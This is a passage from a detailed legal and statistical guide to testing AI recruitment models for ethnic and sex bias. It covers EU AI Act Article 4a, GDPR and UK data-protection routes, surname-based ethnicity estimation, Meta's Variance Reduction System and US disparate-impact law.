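Relying on consent can also make the results misleading. Suppose a model shortlists 290 of 1,000 applicants from an ethnic majority and 230 of 1,000 from a minority. The impact ratio is 23% ÷ 29%, or 0.79, which just fails clause 2. Now suppose that only 600 of the minority applicants agree to state their ethnicity, and that confident applicants with strong CVs are more willing to agree, so the 600 include 168 of the 230 shortlisted. The company then measures a minority rate of 28%. If the majority's rate stays at 29%, the ratio is 0.97 and the release passes.

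A different exception would not solve this, because no exception requires anyone to answer. It would only give the company firmer legal grounds for processing the answers it does receive.

### Did the EU need a new exception?

The other exceptions in Article 9 are poorly suited to routine bias testing. The exception for legal claims may help after an applicant has sued, but it hardly justifies collecting everybody's ethnicity in advance. The exceptions for employment law, substantial public interest and statistics apply only if another EU or national law authorises the use, and few national laws did so for testing software.

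The legal scholars Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded in *Using Sensitive Data to Prevent Discrimination by Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that in many circumstances the GDPR prohibits using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to test AI systems for discrimination. Their example was an AI recruitment system that rejects people of a certain ethnicity, although nobody planned it.

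They then mapped the arguments for and against a new exception. The argument for one is that an organisation can hardly correct ethnic discrimination it cannot detect. The arguments against are that storing people's ethnicity or religion is itself an intrusion, that the data can leak, and that a company could claim to be fighting bias while collecting sensitive data for another purpose.

Security rules can deal with much of the risk of leaks and misuse, but they don't make a company correct a disparity it finds when testing its model. If the company leaves the disparity alone, applicants have given up some privacy for no benefit. The case for an exception therefore depends a good deal on whether companies act on their results.

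EU legislators chose a narrow exception. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, let providers of high-risk systems use special category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It did not cover an employer that bought such a system, or the maker of a system outside the high-risk list. It never came into use, because legislators moved its contents to Article 4a a few days before the high-risk rules were originally due to start.

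### How Article 4a came about

The change began with the European Commission's simplification package of November 2025, which had one proposal on the AI Act and another on the GDPR and related laws. According to a paper from the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, the aim on this point was to let providers and deployers of "all AI systems and models" use special category data for bias work, with appropriate safeguards. The Commission's draft also dropped the standard of strict necessity.

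The EU's data-protection authorities responded in Joint Opinion 1/2026, which the EDPB issued on 20 January with the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' own use of data. In their announcement, which Malta's data-protection authority (IDPC) reproduced as *EDPB and EDPS support streamlining AI Act implementation* (2026), they supported making the Act easier to apply but insisted that simplification must not lower the protection of fundamental rights. On bias testing, they wanted strict limits on any use of special category data, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

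Critics outside government objected more harshly, mostly to the package as a whole. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that trade unions, consumer organisations and many civil-society groups called it the biggest step backwards for digital fundamental rights.

The governments restored the strict necessity test in their own negotiating text, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*. They reached a provisional deal with the European Parliament on 7 May 2026, and Parliament then approved it by 423 votes to 57, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. The deal covers the wider range of users the Commission wanted, with the stricter test its critics wanted and all the safeguards of the old Article 10(5).

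### Who may use Article 4a, and for what

Paragraph 1 applies to providers of high-risk systems, so it covers the vendor of the CV model. Providers that meet six conditions may "exceptionally" use special category data to the extent strictly necessary for the bias detection and correction that the Act will require of them.

Paragraph 2 applies to deployers of high-risk systems, such as an employer that uses the CV model, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They must meet the same six conditions, and they must also be looking for bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. One example in the recitals is scoring tools for public permits and licences, which can shut certain groups out of public services.

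The last sentence of *Article 4a*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full, provides that paragraph 2 creates no obligation to look for bias. This does not affect the vendor's duty to do so under Article 10. It also protects employers less than it appears to, because an employer that never tested can no longer tell a court that data-protection law prevented it from testing.

Article 4a provides the EU law needed to rely on the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest. The rest of the GDPR still applies, including its rules on legal bases and impact assessments.

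The AI Act's definition of an AI system excludes software that only follows rules written by people. An employer that screens CVs with a hand-written points formula, or has recruiters read them, cannot rely on Article 4a to check for ethnic bias, though neither method is obviously fairer than screening with AI.

### What "strictly necessary" means for the sample

In a 2023 case about biometric and genetic records in Bulgaria, the Court of Justice held that "strictly necessary" in a related law on police data calls for a more rigorous check than "necessary" alone. Counsel can expect a regulator to ask both whether the company needs ethnicity data and how much it needs.

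Statistics can help with the answer. When two groups of n people have selection rates p₁ and p₂, chance alone makes the gap between the rates vary by about

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

This quantity is the standard error, and analysts usually want a gap of at least two standard errors before they rule out chance. With rates of 29% and 23% and 200 people in each group, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points, so the 6-point gap could easily be luck. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error is 2.0 points, and the gap is three times the standard error.

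A vendor that scores 50,000 people from each group would therefore struggle to show that it strictly needs everyone's ethnicity. It could defend a random sample much more easily, though the sample may still have to be large. If one applicant in ten belongs to the minority, the company must question roughly 10,000 people to reach 1,000 minority applicants, and more if some decline. Testing each type of job separately requires more people still. Clause 1 has the company record everyone's ethnicity without any such calculation to justify it.

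### The six conditions applied to clause 1

| Condition | What the company must do | Effect on clause 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Other data first | Show that synthetic, anonymised or other data could not do the job effectively | Requires a trial before any collection |
| (b) Limits on re-use | Apply technical limits on re-use and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) | Ordinary engineering work |
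| (c) Controlled access | Restrict and document access, and bind authorised staff to confidentiality | Ordinary administrative work |
| (d) No other parties | Stop other parties from receiving or accessing the data | Disrupts the usual flow of data from employers to the vendor |
| (e) Deletion | Delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Rules out a permanent test file |
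| (f) Written reasons | Record why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not do | A short memo, which depends on the trial under (a) |

Conditions (a), (d) and (e) cause most of the trouble.

The company can first test with other data, such as invented CVs. Its engineers copy 1,000 CVs, change only the applicants' names to suggest a different ethnicity, and check whether the shortlist changes. This is a good test for a model that reacts to names, but it misses one that reacts to something else.

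Suppose 5% of majority applicants and 35% of minority applicants have foreign degrees, and the model shortlists 30% of applicants with a local degree and 10% of those with a foreign one. Out of 1,000 applicants from each group, it shortlists 290 from the majority (285 + 5) and 230 from the minority (195 + 35), a ratio of 0.79, as before. Changing the applicants' names doesn't change who is shortlisted, so the test gives a perfect score of 1.00.

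Engineers could build the pattern of degrees into the invented CVs, but they would need to know the 5% and 35% figures, which depend on the ethnicity of real applicants. Official statistics may supply rough figures for a whole country, but not for the people who apply for warehouse jobs in Rotterdam. The company can therefore often meet condition (a) if it runs the simpler tests and records what they missed.

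Employers collect applicants' details, and the vendor builds and tests the model. Condition (d), which bars other parties from receiving the data, seems to forbid an employer from passing its applicants' ethnicity to the vendor. The vendor can instead collect the answers itself through a voluntary form on the application page, so that the employer never holds them. Or each employer can run the vendor's testing software on its own records and send back only totals, such as 230 out of 1,000. The second arrangement is safer for privacy, but totals are of little use for retraining the model, and a small employer may have too few applicants for a reliable result.

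Lawyers can reasonably disagree about how far the condition extends. The GDPR's definition of "third party" excludes processors, which are contractors that handle data only on a controller's instructions, such as a cloud host or a hired testing firm. Article 4a refers to "other parties", which may be broader. On the strictest reading, a company could not store the file with a cloud provider at all. That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the AI Act, which gives market regulators access to providers' testing data. Until somebody settles the point, it is safer to test in-house, encrypt the file and keep the keys from the cloud host. An outside audit like the one Workday commissioned in New York would carry more legal risk in the EU if the auditors handled individual ethnicity records.

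Replacing names with codes probably doesn't solve the problem either. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice accepted that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people it describes. But a vendor that already holds the applicants' CVs can usually identify them.

Clause 2 requires a test at every release, but condition (e) prevents the company from reusing one labelled set of applicants each time. If the ratio is 0.79 and retraining raises it to 0.86, the company has arguably corrected the bias and must delete the ethnicity records, even if the next release is due a month later. It will then need to ask new applicants for their ethnicity. If a release passes the first time, there is no bias to correct, so the retention period determines when the company must delete the records, and the company should choose a short one.

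Clause 5, under which the legal department keeps the test results, is compatible with this if the results are totals. However, once the records are deleted, the company can no longer check new claims, such as a rejected applicant's argument that the model is fair overall but not for night-shift jobs. Counsel should agree beforehand which breakdowns to calculate while the records exist. Totals for very small groups need care, since a count of one shortlisted Roma applicant at one warehouse could identify the person.

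A version of clause 1 that counsel could approve for recorded data in the EU might read:

> The company records applicants' sex for bias testing, in a file that neither recruiters nor the model can read. It asks a sample of applicants for their ethnicity only after tests on other data have proved inadequate, and explains in writing why. Only named staff may see the answers. The company deletes the answers once it has corrected the disparity or after three months, whichever comes first, and keeps only totals.

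The three-month period is a choice, because Article 4a does not specify a length. The redraft leaves out estimated ethnicity, which raises further problems. Article 4a does not settle whether a particular correction amounts to discrimination.

### Guidance and reform still to come

Official guidance could settle the meaning of "other parties". The Commission and the EDPB have promised joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments* that the two bodies would not wait for the pending legislation and would publish a draft for consultation within months. In June, a draft was still expected soon, and perhaps a final version by the end of the year, according to *A view from Brussels* from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. No draft seems to have appeared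 by early December 2026, so counsel has to advise without one.

The proposal to amend the GDPR is also unfinished. Member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and according to Rudl, Parliament should settle its own position in February. The two sides can negotiate a final text only after that. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026), an overview of how the AI Act and the GDPR overlap, still listed the proposal as in progress at the end of October.

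This reform would add a new exception to Article 9 for the development and operation of AI, but it wouldn't solve clause 1's problem with ethnicity data. According to a Council of the EU paper on the Commission's draft, the exception covers only a controller that does not aim to use special category data but ends up with some anyway. The law firm Osborne Clarke likewise describes the exception as covering sensitive data that turns up in training or testing sets even though the purpose does not require it.

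The exception does not cover ethnicity data that a company needs for a bias test and collects on purpose. It might cover the CVs the company uses as training data, some of which mention a disability or a church. Even there the boundary is unclear, and according to the slides on the simplification package, the data-protection authorities asked for more clarity about it in February.

The Commission also wanted the reform to narrow the definition of personal data, which might have taken some coded test files outside the GDPR for companies unable to identify the people in them. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states rejected this change. The EDPS had warned that it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Counsel should therefore keep treating a coded ethnicity file as special category data.

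### The UK route

Article 4a does not apply in UK law, where the Data Protection Act 2018 addresses the same problem. Paragraph 8 of Schedule 1, which lawyers call the equality-monitoring condition, allows an organisation to use certain special category data where necessary to identify or keep under review whether groups have equal opportunity or treatment, with a view to promoting or maintaining that equality. The condition does not require consent, and British employers have long relied on it for the diversity forms at the end of job applications.

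| | EU: Article 4a | UK: equality-monitoring condition |
|---|---|---|
| What the organisation may test | AI systems and models | Any practice, including human recruiters |
| Data | All special category data | Racial or ethnic origin, religious or philosophical beliefs, health, sexual orientation |
| Standard | Strictly necessary, and only if other data will not do | Necessary |
| Sharing | No access by other parties | Ordinary data-protection rules |
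| Deletion | When the company has corrected the bias or the retention period ends | When the organisation no longer needs the data |

Under this condition, the organisation may not use the data for measures or decisions about a particular person, which is a serious obstacle to any correction that takes an applicant's ethnicity into account when the model scores her CV. It may not use the data in a way likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. It must stop using a person's data if that person gives it written notice and a reasonable time to comply. It also needs a short policy document that explains how it complies with data-protection principles and how long it keeps the data.

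In its guidance on AI and data protection, the ICO treats the equality-monitoring condition and explicit consent as possible routes for testing an AI system for discrimination, and says organisations also need a lawful basis. It put the guidance under review after Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025, but the Act left the equality-monitoring condition in place.

Clause 1 is therefore close to lawful in the UK for recorded ethnicity. An employer can share its monitoring data with the vendor for testing if it has told applicants that a software vendor will use their answers and the contract limits what the vendor does with them. Many diversity forms state only that the employer will use the answers to monitor its own recruitment, and would need new wording before the employer shares the data.

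A company with customers in both Britain and the EU gains less than it might expect by doing all its ethnicity testing in Britain. If the company is established in the EU, the EU's GDPR covers its activities there wherever the applicants live, so meeting the UK condition alone would not be enough. Totals from a British test would also count as "other data" under condition (a), and a regulator in Berlin could fairly ask why they did not suffice. The best answer is that British figures show little about how the model treats applicants of Turkish origin in Germany or Roma applicants in Slovakia.

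## How can bias be tested without recorded protected attributes?

Under the second half of clause 1, the company estimates an applicant's ethnicity when she has not stated it. The usual method uses surnames and addresses. It comes from US health research, and lenders and their regulators adopted it because the law stops most lenders from asking about race. The estimates can be useful, but they can also make a release appear to pass when it should fail. In the EU and the UK, they are normally special category data themselves, so the company must still follow the rules for such data.

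### Why the data is missing

In recruitment, data on protected attributes is mostly missing because applicants decline to give it. US employers may ask applicants about race and sex, and many do so on a voluntary form that hiring managers don't see. Some applicants leave the form blank because they doubt that it is kept from hiring managers.

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars US lenders from asking applicants for credit cards, car loans and other non-mortgage credit about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. This gives loan officers less opportunity to discriminate, but it also leaves the lender's own testers without that information when they check for bias.

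Regulation B has an exception for a "self-test", a study that a lender runs to check its own compliance. For a self-test, the lender may ask applicants about protected characteristics such as race. It must tell them that they need not answer, that it wants the information to monitor compliance, and that federal law forbids it to discriminate based on their answer or their refusal to answer. The law also gives self-test results some protection from disclosure. Lenders seem to have made little use of the exception, perhaps because a question about race on a credit card form looks suspicious even when it is worded politely.

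The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from Regulation B in a rule that took effect in July 2026. The limits on what lenders may ask stayed the same, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a National Consumer Law Center guide for consumer lawyers.

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires mortgage lenders to collect and report applicants' race and ethnicity. If someone who applies in person declines to answer, the loan officer must record a guess based on appearance or surname. By contrast, lenders generally may not ask about race when someone applies for a car loan.

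Neither rule applies to the CV-screening company, but state privacy law may. Most general US state privacy laws require consent before a company uses data revealing racial or ethnic origin, and Colorado's rules extend this requirement to inferences. Most of these laws exclude job applicants, but California's covers them. It lets people limit some uses of their sensitive data and see what a company holds about them, though it does not require consent in advance.

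People's right to see data about them matters for clause 1. A legal specialist told Andrus and colleagues that it was still unclear under certain laws whether a company must hand over inferred data on request, and worried about whether people knew that companies were inferring it. California's attorney general concluded in a 2022 opinion that inferences are personal information a company must disclose. An applicant there who left the ethnicity question blank could therefore ask for her file and find the company's guess about her ethnicity in it.

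### How surname-and-place estimation works

The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines two facts that say little on their own, a person's surname and the area where she lives:

P(race given surname and place) ∝ P(race given surname) × P(place given race)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results so they add up to 1. Suppose there are only two groups, A and B, and the company wants to estimate one applicant's group.

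1. Census tables show that 60% of people with her surname belong to A and 40% to B.
2. Census figures for her area show that 1% of all A members in the country live there, compared with 0.1% of all B members.
3. For A, the product is 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.006. For B, it is 0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004.
4. The two products add up to 0.0064, so the probability that she belongs to A is 0.006 ÷ 0.0064, or about 0.94.

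The surname alone was weak evidence. Most of the evidence came from her address, because members of A are ten times as likely to live there.

A newer version adds first names. Without the first name, the odds in this example are 15 to 1 in favour of A. If the applicant's first name is three times as common in B as in A, the odds fall to 5 to 1 and the probability of A falls to 0.83.

The calculation assumes that, within each group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) points out that this is often false, since relatives with the same surname may live near each other. A surname taken from a husband causes a different error, because it is evidence about his family.

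The method also needs good census data. The US Census Bureau publishes tables of surnames by race, but the French and German censuses do not ask about ethnicity. A company estimating which applicants in Hamburg are of Turkish origin would have to rely on lists of "Turkish" names compiled from other sources, with errors that are hard to check.

### How wrong the answers can be

The CFPB used these estimates in its 2013 case against Ally Bank, which cost the car lender $98 million. Critics objected that guesses about race were too weak a basis for such a large penalty, and later studies found that the estimates could overstate disparities. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why.

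Given a probability of group membership such as 0.94, testers commonly pick a cutoff, often 50%, and count everyone above it as a full member of the group. Chen and colleagues illustrate the resulting error with a lender that has applicants from two neighbourhoods. The richer one has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the lender approves them all. The poorer one has 30 from A and 70 from B, and the lender rejects them all. The true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B. A tester who knows only the neighbourhoods counts everybody in the richer one as A and everybody in the poorer one as B, and so reports rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points instead of 40.

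Chen and colleagues instead propose a weighted estimate, in which each person counts partly towards both groups. A resident of the richer neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of an A member and 0.3 of a B member. In this example, the weighted rates are 70% and 30%, which match the true rates exactly.

Weighting works there because the lender treats neighbours alike whatever their race. Now suppose the CV model marks down CVs with names typical of group B. There are 1,000 applicants from each neighbourhood, with the same 70/30 split, and in both neighbourhoods the model shortlists 30% of A members and 20% of B members. The second row of the table shows the results.

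| | True rates, A and B | Cutoff at 50% | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender that approves by neighbourhood | 70% and 30% (ratio 0.43) | 100% and 0% (0.00) | 70% and 30% (0.43) |
| CV model that marks down group B | 30% and 20% (ratio 0.67) | 27% and 23% (0.85) | 25.8% and 24.2% (0.94) |

The CV model fails clause 2 by a wide margin, but both methods show it passing because each estimated group contains many members of the other, which brings the two averages closer together. Surnames and small areas together usually separate groups better than 70/30, which makes the error smaller. But the error hides discrimination when the model reacts to ethnicity itself, which is the case a hiring company should worry about most.

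Chen and colleagues tested their theory on public mortgage records, which include applicants' actual race, using only location as the proxy. The cutoff method generally overstated the disparity, and the size of the error depended strongly on the cutoff. Weighting tended to understate the disparity. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites a study of small-business loan applications on the US marketplace Lendio. In that study, weighting put the gap in approval rates at 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points when the researchers estimated race from images. The image-based figure is also an estimate, so the true gap is uncertain.

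Xin and colleagues matched North Carolina voters' self-reported race with car insurance premiums for their postal areas. They ran the kind of regression that fair-lending examiners use to compare groups after allowing for other factors, once with self-reported race and once with estimated race. Misclassification mixed the groups together, which pulled the estimated disparities towards the majority's figures even when the method classified most people correctly. The errors also varied with an area's racial make-up and income, which could make the estimated disparities too large or too small.

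Lenders told Black and colleagues that US regulators prescribe no exact test, so a company could try several cutoffs and report the one with the most favorable result. Counsel should have the company choose a cutoff before anyone sees the results.

A more honest approach is to report a range of possible disparities. Xin and colleagues cite work by Kallus and others, published in 2022, showing that a proxy generally cannot determine the true disparity without further assumptions. In the CV example, the tester knows that the model shortlisted 270 people from one neighbourhood and 230 from the other. Based on those totals alone, all 500 could belong to A, or all 500 could belong to B. Better proxies and extra assumptions narrow the range. One recent correction method assumes that a surname has no effect on the outcome once race, place and the other recorded facts are known. But if the model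 reads names on CVs, that assumption is what the company is trying to test.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

The largest public example of using estimated race to control bias is in advertising. In June 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's owner, over the algorithms that decide which users see housing adverts. The two sides settled within a week, according to the department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System, which it later extended to adverts for jobs and credit.

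For each advert, the system compares the eligible audience, meaning active users who fit the advertiser's targeting criteria, with the people who saw the advert. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and postal area, assigning a person to a group when the probability exceeds 50%.

"Variance" in this system is half the sum of the differences between the two audiences. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give an example in which men make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 40% of an advert's impressions, an impression being one showing of the advert:

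½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1

To fix this, the system would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men. It does so by raising or lowering the advertiser's bid when it could show the advert to a particular person, then measuring again.

Meta designed the system so that the part that changes the bids never receives anyone's race. *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (Meta, 2023) explains that this part receives only totals and limited information about each viewer. Meta also adds random noise to the totals, a technique called differential privacy. If the true count for a group is 412, the system might use 409 or 417. Meta chooses the amount of noise so that the result would be about equally likely whether or not any one person was in the data, which prevents anyone from working out a user's estimated race by watching the count change.

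Imana and colleagues question how much this protects, since anyone who knows a person's surname and postal area can run the public formula. They also note that Meta has not published the strength of the noise, which makes its results harder for outsiders to check. Noise is a bigger problem for small companies. If an employer shortlists 9 of 30 majority applicants and 7 of 30 minority applicants, the impact ratio is 0.78. If noise changes the 7 to an 8, the ratio rises to 0.89 and the released result passes.

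Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and pays, checked compliance every four months. The targets concern the share of housing adverts with a variance below 10% or 5%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for adverts with more than 1,000 impressions between May and August 2024:

| Measure | Target share of adverts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
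| Sex, variance up to 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse recalculated these figures from totals that Meta supplied and matched Meta's numbers exactly. This confirms the arithmetic, but Guidehouse had no access to individual records from the period. It accepted the 50% cutoff for race as normal practice, although its tests on artificial data showed that the results were sensitive to that cutoff.

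Meta could meet the targets without showing the adverts to more people. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) gives the example of an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times, which has zero variance. Meta could also meet the targets by showing an advert to fewer men and no more women. Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical adverts with and without the system, and found that it reduced variance but that the adverts reached fewer people for the same money. When the researchers instead split the budget between groups themselves, the adverts reached more people in every group than under Meta's system, and cost less. The higher cost therefore came from Meta's design, and other designs could avoid it.

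The Justice Department announced in 2023 that court oversight would run until 27 June 2026. The latest report on its case page is from October 2024, and Guidehouse, which wrote it, updated it that December. Since oversight was due to end, neither Meta nor the department seems to have said publicly whether the system is still running. The settlement presumably no longer requires Meta to keep it.

### Other ways to fill the gap

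A company can match its records to a source where people have already stated their race. Imana and colleagues used North Carolina's voter file, which includes race, to study adverts on Meta. Meta tells advertisers where people saw an advert but not their race, so the researchers uploaded lists of only Black voters from some areas and only white voters from others, then inferred viewers' race from their location. Few places publish such records, and an EU country is unlikely to start.

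A company can also use a trusted third party. Applicants give their ethnicity to an independent body, the company sends that body its shortlist, and the body returns only totals. This keeps the answers away from recruiters, but it is risky in the EU because of the condition in Article 4a against giving other parties access.

Encrypted computation can count applicants' answers about minority status without any single organisation holding them. For example, two independent organisations could each run a server, with software that counts a minority applicant as 1 and everyone else as 0. A minority applicant's browser picks a random number, say 57, and sends 57 to the first server and −56 to the second. Neither organisation can work out her answer from its own number. The employer tells both organisations which applicants it shortlisted, and each adds up its numbers for those people. Adding the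 two sums gives the number of minority applicants on the shortlist, which might be 230. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which the size of a number doesn't reveal the answer. The method doesn't protect applicants' answers if the two organisations secretly pool their data, and it does nothing about applicants who decline to answer.

Testing with invented CVs requires no real person's data, but it misses patterns that exist only among real applicants, such as foreign degrees. A company can also estimate each group's share of shortlisted and rejected applicants without assigning anyone to a group. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) develops this approach, called quantification. It suits bias testing because clause 2 requires only group totals.

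### When a guess is special category data

In Europe, the main legal question is whether an inference is special category data. The Court of Justice largely settled this in August 2022, in case C-184/20. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required some people to publish declarations of interests, which could include the name of a spouse or partner. Because a reader could deduce a person's sexual orientation from the partner's name, the Court held that publishing the name was processing of special category data.

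Two later judgments rule out the obvious arguments that clause 1 falls outside the ban. In its 2023 judgment about Meta, the Court said that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so it also covers wrong guesses. In a 2024 case about a German online pharmacy, it treated customers' orders as health data even though the medicines were only probably for the customers themselves. An inference with a probability of 0.94 is therefore unlikely to fall outside the ban merely because it is uncertain.

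Read literally, these cases could make every list of surnames special category data. The ICO's guidance takes a narrower view, treating names as special category data when an organisation processes them specifically because they indicate ethnicity or religion. Clause 1 fails even on that view, since the company would look at the surnames only to infer ethnicity.

Copying Meta's safeguards would not solve this. Adding noise and reporting totals protects the results, but the company must first calculate a probability for each applicant, and the GDPR applies to that step even if the company deletes the probability immediately. Quantification probably has the same problem, because the software still analyses each person's data to infer information about ethnicity.

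The company would therefore need Article 4a or the UK's equality-monitoring condition for its estimates, as it does for recorded answers. The case for estimating is weaker, because an estimate is hard to call strictly necessary when a voluntary sample would give better data. The ICO's *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?* gives as its example of lawful testing an organisation that asks a sample of job applicants about their religion to check a CV-scoring system. Estimating an answer for an applicant who left the question blank also overrides their choice not to give one.

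In November 2024, the ICO published its audits of companies that make AI recruitment tools and criticised those that guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity, often from just a name, instead of asking. It found that the guesses were not accurate enough to monitor bias effectively, and that companies often made them without a lawful basis and without the applicants' knowledge. A company could correct the last two faults by documenting its legal grounds and telling applicants, but it can't do much about the accuracy.

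In the US, by contrast, some regulators are encouraging companies to estimate protected attributes. Xin and colleagues report that Colorado's draft testing framework for insurers and a circular letter from New York's insurance regulator both allow insurers to use inferred race when they lack the real data. Lenders may use estimates to test a model but not to decide who gets a loan.

Counsel would therefore probably strike the second half of clause 1 for the EU and the UK, and keep a limited version for California:

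> The company does not estimate any applicant's ethnicity in the EU or the UK. In California, named testers may estimate ethnicity from surnames and postal areas to check whether the applicants who stated their ethnicity are typical of all applicants. The testers choose their method before they see the results and report a range. Recruiters and the model never receive the estimates, and the company tells applicants that it makes these estimates.

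This redraft includes no promise to delete the Californian estimates after each test. California requires employers to keep data from automated hiring tools for four years, and counsel would have to check whether this rule covers the estimates.

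## When does a statistical disparity count as unlawful discrimination?

A disparity is unlawful when an employer's practice causes it, it is too large or too persistent to dismiss, and the employer cannot justify it. Courts in the US, the EU and the UK do not decide this from a single number. Clause 2 of the sample policy passes any release with an impact ratio of at least 80%. That ratio measures only the size of the gap, and it is sometimes misleading even about that.

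### What an 80% threshold misses

The release in the example shortlisted 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, so the selection rate for women was 0.70 times the rate for men. Lawyers often find it easier to argue from the number of people missing from the shortlist. The model shortlisted 25.5% of all applicants, so at equal rates it would have shortlisted 255 women, 45 more than it did.

Statisticians also want to know how often chance alone would produce such a gap. The pooled two-proportion test assumes that men and women really have the same selection rate, uses the combined rate p as the best estimate of it, and expresses the gap in standard errors:

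z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

z = 0.09 ÷ √(0.255 × 0.745 × 0.002) ≈ 4.6

If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur about four times in a million. Suppose the engineers change the model, and the next release shortlists 276 men and 234 women. The ratio is 0.85, which passes clause 2, but z is about 2.2, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about three times in a hundred.

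| Shortlisted men and women | Impact ratio | Clause 2 | Women missing | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 and 210 of 1,000 each | 0.70 | Fails | 45 | 4.6 |
| 276 and 234 of 1,000 each | 0.85 | Passes | 21 | 2.2 |
| 3 and 2 of 10 each | 0.67 | Fails | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 25,800 and 25,200 of 100,000 each | 0.98 | Passes | 300 | 3.1 |

A small employer can fail clause 2 because of one applicant. A large job board can have a gap that is certainly real but only 0.6 percentage points wide. The z-score can't replace the ratio because it measures how surprising a gap is, which depends heavily on the number of applicants.

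The ratio can also hide large differences in rejection rates because it compares selection rates. Suppose a lenient version of the model rejects 5% of men and 15% of women. Women are three times as likely to be rejected, but the selection rates are 95% and 85%, so the ratio is a comfortable 0.89.

### The four-fifths rule is a guideline

The 80% figure entered US law through the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies would generally treat a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning a disparity the employer has to justify. They would generally not treat a higher rate that way.

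Clause 2 leaves out two qualifications from the same paragraph of the guidelines. A smaller gap may still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant. The 276 and 234 result could fall under the first qualification, and the 3 and 2 result falls under the second.

The four-fifths rule indicated which cases the agencies were likely to pursue, but it did not bind judges, so an employer that met it could still be found liable. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), four Supreme Court justices described it as no more than a rule of thumb for the courts. US judges often also consider statistical significance, and many treat a gap of two or three standard errors as suspicious, a benchmark the Supreme Court mentioned in a 1977 case about jury selection. Federal agencies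 have since retreated from disparate-impact enforcement, but rejected applicants can still sue under Title VII.

### The US test for disparate impact

The doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department. When Title VII took effect, it allowed workers into the better departments only if they had a high school diploma and passed two aptitude tests, with some exceptions for existing staff. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees who had joined without a diploma were doing the work well. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Black workers, and held that a requirement that excludes a group and has no demonstrable link to the job is unlawful even if the employer's intent is good.

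In 1989 the Court made such claims much harder to win. Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote the test into Title VII:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer manages that, the claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists and the employer refuses to adopt it.

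For the CV model, the claimant would probably identify the practice as the model with its cutoff. She might not be able to say which of several hundred features hurt her, but the 1991 Act lets a claimant challenge a whole decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. The employer can't defend the practice by pointing to its final hires. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted a larger share of its Black candidates than of its white ones, but it still lost because the test had denied individual Black candidates the chance to compete. Similarly, an employer that interviews 210 women and 300 men can't defend the shortlist by hiring a larger share of the women it interviewed.

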